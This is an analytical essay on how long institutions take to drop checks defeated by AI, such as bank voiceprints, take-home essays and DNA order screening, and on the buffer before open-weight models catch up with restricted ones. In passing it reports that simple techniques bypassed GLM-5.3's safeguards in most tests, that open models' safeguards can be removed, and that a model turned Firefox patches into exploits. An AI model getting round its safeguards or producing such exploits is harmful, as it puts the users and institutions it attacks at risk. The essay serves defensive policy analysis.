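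The lags over AI are therefore not unusually long. RapidSSL's lag over MD5 was four years, about the same as Lloyds' 45-month lag over cloned voices, and completely replacing a hash function has taken decades. But banks had less notice of voice cloning. Researchers found weaknesses 11 years before anyone produced a collision in MD5 and 12 years before anyone produced one in SHA-1, which is long enough for an institution that needs four years to replace a check. Researchers could also express each advance as the number of computations an attack needed and compare it with what a computer could do. Banks had no such number for voice cloning, and the first well-known demonstration against a bank came in the same month that the technology is estimated to have become available.

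### The case for waiting

Delay can be sensible, because a warning about AI may be wrong. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 30% chance that one of its checks has failed. Replacing it costs £2 million, and if the warning is right, each month of delay costs £100,000. The bank should wait six months for better evidence, because waiting costs £180,000 on average and gives it a 70% chance of avoiding an unnecessary £2 million.

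But this argument justifies waiting only until the evidence arrives. If the warning turns out to be right and the bank waits another 39 months, it loses £3.9 million, nearly twice the price of the replacement. Getting the evidence may also take less than six months, because a bank could test its own phone line with a consenting employee's cloned voice in the same week as the warning.

A defeated check may also be worth keeping as one layer among several, but an institution that keeps it for this reason should say so and stop telling customers that nobody else can get in.

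The most general defence of delay is that new technology always takes time to spread. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI's economic effects will come slowly because firms first have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. They also point out that programs had for years been better at finding software flaws than unaided humans, without overwhelming defenders, who used the same programs. A supervisor who remembered this might reasonably have asked what was new about Mythos.

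This only partly excuses a bank or a university, though. In their own essay, they write that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A student with a chatbot doesn't either. The institution needs committees and contracts before it can act, while the person cheating it can start the same evening, so slow adoption both delays AI's benefits and leaves the institution exposed for longer.

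### An alarm that came early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing prose, and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this was meant to leave time between releases to study risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said that malicious use of the version then available could still change the release plan.

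That did not happen. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. By then several researchers had reproduced all or part of the model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and one had announced he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

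Most institutions ignored GPT-2 when it was announced in February 2019, and they were right to keep their checks that year. A university that had abolished take-home essays that month would have acted 45 months before ChatGPT made them easy to fake.

Some of what OpenAI wrote that November looks much better now. It expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. It also warned that its own detector, which caught about 95% of GPT-2's writing, was too inaccurate to rely on alone. Universities began using Turnitin's detector 41 months later based on similar figures. OpenAI's prediction that detection would get harder as models grew was less accurate, since the best detectors now catch nearly all undisguised AI text.

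The sensible response in 2019 was to do nothing yet but decide what would justify another look. A university that had decided to review its essays once anyone could get coherent ones for free would have started in November 2022. Dismissing the warning seemed just as sensible for three years, but it left the university with no reason to check again.

### The cases that are missing

Slow institutions are easier to find than quick ones. Suppose checks fail at a steady rate, and half of the affected institutions drop theirs after 10 months and half after 40. The average lag is 25 months. A researcher who looks on a random day for institutions still using a defeated check is four times as likely to find a slow one as a quick one, so the average lag among those found is 34 months.

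The voiceprint cases are especially vulnerable to this bias, since they are in the table only because evidence of continued use survives. If 1,000 institutions had been using voice recognition in February 2023 and dropped it with an average delay of a year, about 24 would still have been using it 45 months later. Those 24 would have live web pages describing the service, while most of the other 976 would have left no trace. The four open cases are therefore compatible with banks in general having responded fairly quickly, and it would be a mistake to estimate λ from them.

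Other gaps may bias the result in the opposite direction. If nobody has tested a check in public, its failure has no known date, and the institution using it may be further behind than Lloyds. Invisible failures seem to produce long lags, but the evidence for this is weaker because the comparison leaves out the least visible ones.

A fairer estimate would start from a list of institutions that somebody drew up before knowing how they would respond. For voice recognition, the six American banks that Senator Brown wrote to in May 2023 are such a list. Finding out when, if ever, each bank stopped using voice recognition would give a small but much less biased set of lags.

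## What the lag means for defending against dangerous capabilities

A bank that takes three years to notice that AI can clone voices puts its customers' money at risk. If power companies or DNA suppliers were as slow to notice a more dangerous capability, people could die. AI companies can withhold such a capability for a while, but the delay helps only if other institutions use it to prepare.

### Buying time to adapt

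In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a few leading models and its wide availability. She was answering people who want to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agreed that terrorists might use such models to kill thousands of people. But she argued that once a company reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and someone attacking a power grid needs a certain level of ability, not the best model in the world. Governments can track the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but they would need far more intrusive surveillance to stop everyone else from reaching the level those companies passed two years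 ago, and would probably still fail.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner does favour short delays. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of their best models, and better forecasts would let defenders start preparing sooner. Defenders could use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment or build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Toner warns that even this may not be enough, because somebody might find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

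Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They describe five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three, after the capability has spread. For example, a company worried about cloned voices could publish fewer recordings of its executives, adopt a call-back rule and arrange to freeze stolen money quickly.

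Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. An institution can get stuck at any step. Lloyds knew about synthetic voices but judged the risk manageable. American officials knew about the flaw in DNA screening within weeks but took three years to settle the rules.

### How far behind open-weight models are

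When companies restrict a capability, the buffer lasts at most until somebody releases an open-weight model with the same capability, because users can remove that model's safeguards and its developer can't recall it.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, including Edwards and Emberson (2026) on general ability, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) on hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's own hacking tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it.

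| Date | Estimate by | Ability | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

Raschka's three months is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open model was six months behind.

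The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

A short lag in general ability can also hide a longer one in a particular skill. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. It scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government assessment of hacking ability that July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

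Moonshot's next version largely closed that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the lag in hacking ability had "broadly held" since July, while the models anyone can download had become more capable.

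The buffer could be longer than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that AI companies may have private models that reach a given score months before the public versions do. Large open models also need expensive computers, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that it takes up to a year before consumer hardware can run a model that matches the frontier. Nine months is therefore a reasonable working figure, though rather generous for hacking.

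### How fast the price falls

An attack has to be both possible and cheap. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. It falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

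Suppose an attack costs $10,000 when it first becomes possible. Nine months later it costs about $1,500 if the price falls 13-fold a year, or $3,000 if it falls 5-fold. The price reaches $100 after 22 months at the faster rate and 34 months at the slower one. Criminals who hope to steal €95 million from a bank can therefore start long before it makes sense to attack an ordinary customer's account, so the institutions with the most to lose have the least time to prepare.

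Prices for answering exam questions may be a poor guide to the price of an attack, which also involves failed attempts and human work. Nils Lehr, one of Roodman and Bye's readers, also asked how much of the fall in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss. AISI's figures are more relevant because they cover hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

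### How many institutions would be ready

The sticky-information formula gives a rough estimate of the share of institutions that would update before a buffer runs out. With a nine-month buffer and a mean delay of 36 months, about 22% would update in time. For 90% to do so, the mean delay would have to be about four months.

| Buffer | Ready if mean delay is 36 months | If 12 months | If 4 months | Mean delay needed for 90% |
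|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 22% | 53% | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 15% | 39% | 78% | 2.6 months |
| 9 months | 22% | 53% | 89% | 3.9 months |
| 24 months | 49% | 86% | Over 99% | 10.4 months |

The share of institutions that are ready depends only on the ratio of buffer to delay, so doubling the buffer helps as much as halving the delay. But with a mean delay of 36 months, companies would have to hold a capability back for nearly seven years before 90% of institutions were ready. No current estimate of the open-weight lag is close to that long. Shortening the delay looks much more achievable, because some institutions have already responded in weeks.

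The choice of 36 months is debatable. The median recognition lag in the cases examined earlier is at least 34 months. In this model, a median of 34 months implies a mean of 49, which would leave only 17% of institutions ready after nine months. But those cases probably over-represent slow institutions, so the true mean could be much lower.

The formula also rests on some optimistic assumptions. One is that an institution is protected the moment it updates. If noticing and responding took 18 months each on average, the total would still be 36, but only 9% of institutions would have finished both within nine months. Another is that the lag starts when the capability first appears in a leading model. The banks' lags ran from the month when cloning became cheap, and an institution that waits until then gets no benefit from the buffer. The formula is pessimistic, however, in leaving out warnings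 that reach everyone at once, like the one about Mythos.

### When the average misleads

For fraud, the share of institutions that are ready is a fairly good measure of progress, because each bank that adopts a reliable call-back rule protects its own money. If half the banks adopt one, losses should fall by roughly half, or by less if criminals turn to the banks that haven't.

One DNA supplier with inadequate screening may be enough for someone to obtain the DNA for a pandemic agent. Suppose there are 40 suppliers, and each has a 90% chance of having repaired its screening by the time a dangerous design tool becomes widely available. If they act independently, the chance that all 40 are ready is about 1.5%. Raising that chance to 90% within a nine-month buffer would require cutting the suppliers' mean repair delay to about six weeks. With a mean delay of four months, the slowest of the 40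 would take about 17 months on average.

An attacker still has to find the unprotected supplier, so what happens after a refusal is important. Say 80% of suppliers screen their orders and a buyer can't tell which. If the first supplier to refuse an order reports it and the police stop the buyer, the buyer succeeds 20% of the time. If nobody follows up refusals and the buyer tries five suppliers, the figure is 67%. (The attacker then has to make something that works, which is much harder.)

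Advice and good examples may be enough to reduce fraud, because they shorten the average delay. For DNA orders, governments need to reach the slowest suppliers, which is unlikely without a legal deadline that covers everyone. The American policy of November 2026 sets a deadline, but only for federally funded buyers.

### Telling defenders first

The best evidence for warning defenders before the public comes from DNA screening, where suppliers fixed their software within a week or two of a private report. Anthropic tried something similar on a much larger scale when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during this head start.

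In September 2026, Anthropic researchers judged that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at building exploits. By their account, the head start had lasted about five months. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a reason to stress the danger. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview, 160 to 165, so the head start may have lasted a little longer than five months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

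Either way, defenders found far more flaws than they fixed. More people to write patches would have helped open-source maintainers more than another month of restriction.

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker would still have needed to get people to visit a malicious website. But if a fix reveals a flaw before users receive the fix, the advance warning helps mainly the developer. Software makers therefore have a strong reason to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

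### Tests, expiry dates and triggers

An institution can regularly attack its own checks with the newest AI tools instead of waiting for a warning, as the University of Reading did with its exams. If it tests every six months, a new weakness goes unnoticed for three months on average and six at most, which would leave at least three months of a nine-month buffer for repairs. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience has asked for DNA screening to be tested every six months.

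This works only if testers can use the restricted models. If they had only publicly available tools, they wouldn't learn that a check had failed until criminals could get past it too. AI companies that give early access to banks and software makers could also give it to the people who test voice checks and screening software.

Regular testing can create false confidence. If a cloned voice gets past a bank's check one time in five, a tester who tries three times will miss the weakness about half the time. The tester would need 14 tries for a 95% chance of finding it, assuming the tries are independent. A bank that publishes the result of a small test may become more complacent because it now has evidence that seems to show its check works.

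With an expiry date, a check stops unless somebody argues for keeping it, instead of continuing until somebody argues for removing it. Baylor and Arcadia both dropped their AI detectors when contracts ran out. If every institution had to renew its checks every two years, on dates spread evenly, 37.5% of checks would come up for renewal during a nine-month buffer. With yearly renewal, 75% would.

But people can renew a check without thinking, and they often extend deadlines. NIST's deadline for ending SHA-1 signatures, for example, slipped by three years. Extensions are most likely where a check has no affordable replacement, and those checks also seem to stay in use longest after they fail. Requiring a recent test result for every renewal would at least force somebody to look at whether the check still works.

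Institutions can also agree in advance on what they will do when AI reaches a particular level of capability. This might have helped when OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists on a written test and forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk did not rise. A health ministry that had written down a response to that score could have acted on it in April 2025.

There is little evidence that triggers work in practice, because none of the institutions in the earlier cases is known to have used one. The measure is also hard to choose. In the laboratory trial conducted after o3 reached that score, novices with AI did no better on the main tasks than novices without it, so an expensive response to the score might have come too early. A trigger is safer when it starts something inexpensive, such as testing the check or reviewing stockpiles.

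### Reporting incidents and capabilities

Two other Italian banks fell for similar deceptions while the fraud on Fideuram was still secret. If Fideuram had been required to report the fraud to its supervisor within days, and the supervisor had passed on an anonymized description, those banks would have had more than two months' warning. Bernardi and colleagues recommend incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

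The main weakness of incident reporting is that AI's part in causing harm is often indirect and hard to establish. A bank can't report an intrusion that it mistook for a normal login, and a university won't report an AI-written essay that earned a good mark. Incident reports are most useful for frauds that fail or quickly become obvious. They are much less useful for a pandemic, because the first report might describe the outbreak itself.

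Supervisors can learn about capabilities before any incident occurs if independent testers assess new models and tell them the results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, had also assessed GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

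Such reports go out of date quickly. A bank supervisor who read in July that Kimi K3 was far behind could reasonably have relaxed, but by November Moonshot's next model had matched a leading closed model from June. The tests also leave out the staff and software that defend real networks, so they may overstate what a model can do against a bank. A report on hacking doesn't cover whether voice checks still work. Supervisors would need somebody to turn general findings into a list of the checks that banks rely on.

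The buffer ends when an open model is released. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks covers certain closed models and reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The case against restriction

A company that restricts a powerful model also decides who may use it. Large American banks were using Mythos to check their own systems while euro-area banks were still waiting for access. Bernardi and colleagues list more outside scrutiny, less market concentration and wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models. Clem Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's article that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities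 openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Restriction can also fail. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. If a restricted model had, hypothetically, a 3% chance of leaking each month, it would have a 24% chance of leaking within nine months and an 84% chance within five years. So a restriction will probably hold for a short time but not permanently.

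Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas a model is a file that people can copy.

These objections, several of which Toner makes herself, are strong against indefinite restriction but weaker against a delay of a few months. Anthropic's restriction disadvantaged the banks it left out, but releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have given criminals the same access on the same day as those banks. A fairer access list would address more of the complaint than an open release would.

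### The cost of false alarms

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks people exaggerated the danger of Mythos. He cites, among others, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model. In early October, Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He wrote that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. By the end of October, after a run of critical software flaws, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it".

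Six weeks without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, since attackers also take time to adopt new tools. British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November. But Lambert is right that repeated alarms can use up money and trust. A security team that replaced a system after every frightening announcement would soon lose its budget and have less credibility when a warning was correct.

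The cost of responding to warnings depends a lot on what the response is. Suppose a bank receives a warning about each of ten security checks, and three of the warnings are right. Replacing a check costs £2 million and testing one costs £20,000. If the bank replaces all ten, it spends £20 million, £14 million of it needlessly. If it tests all ten and replaces the three that fail, it spends £6.2 million. Testing is a better policy than ignoring the warnings or replacing every check, unless the tests miss a lot of failures.

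### Resilience without tracking AI

Another view is that institutions should spend less effort tracking what AI can do and more on defences that work regardless. *You can't export control the future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that keeping models from adversaries increasingly matters less than whether organisations can harden and monitor the systems they use, much as they do against fraud. Several of the most successful responses in earlier cases, such as call-back rules and supervised exams, fit this view. Protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals, both on Toner's list, would also help in a natural pandemic.

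General resilience would be the best policy if institutions carried it out. But most victims of the autumn 2026 attacks had evidently not followed old security advice. And it took the announcement of a particular model for euro-area banks to be given a deadline for plans to fix weaknesses they already knew about.

Institutions also can't defend against every attack at once. A hospital with money for one large project this year has to choose between replacing old computers, training staff to call back to confirm payment requests, and stockpiling masks. To choose well, it needs at least a rough idea of which attacks AI will make easy first.
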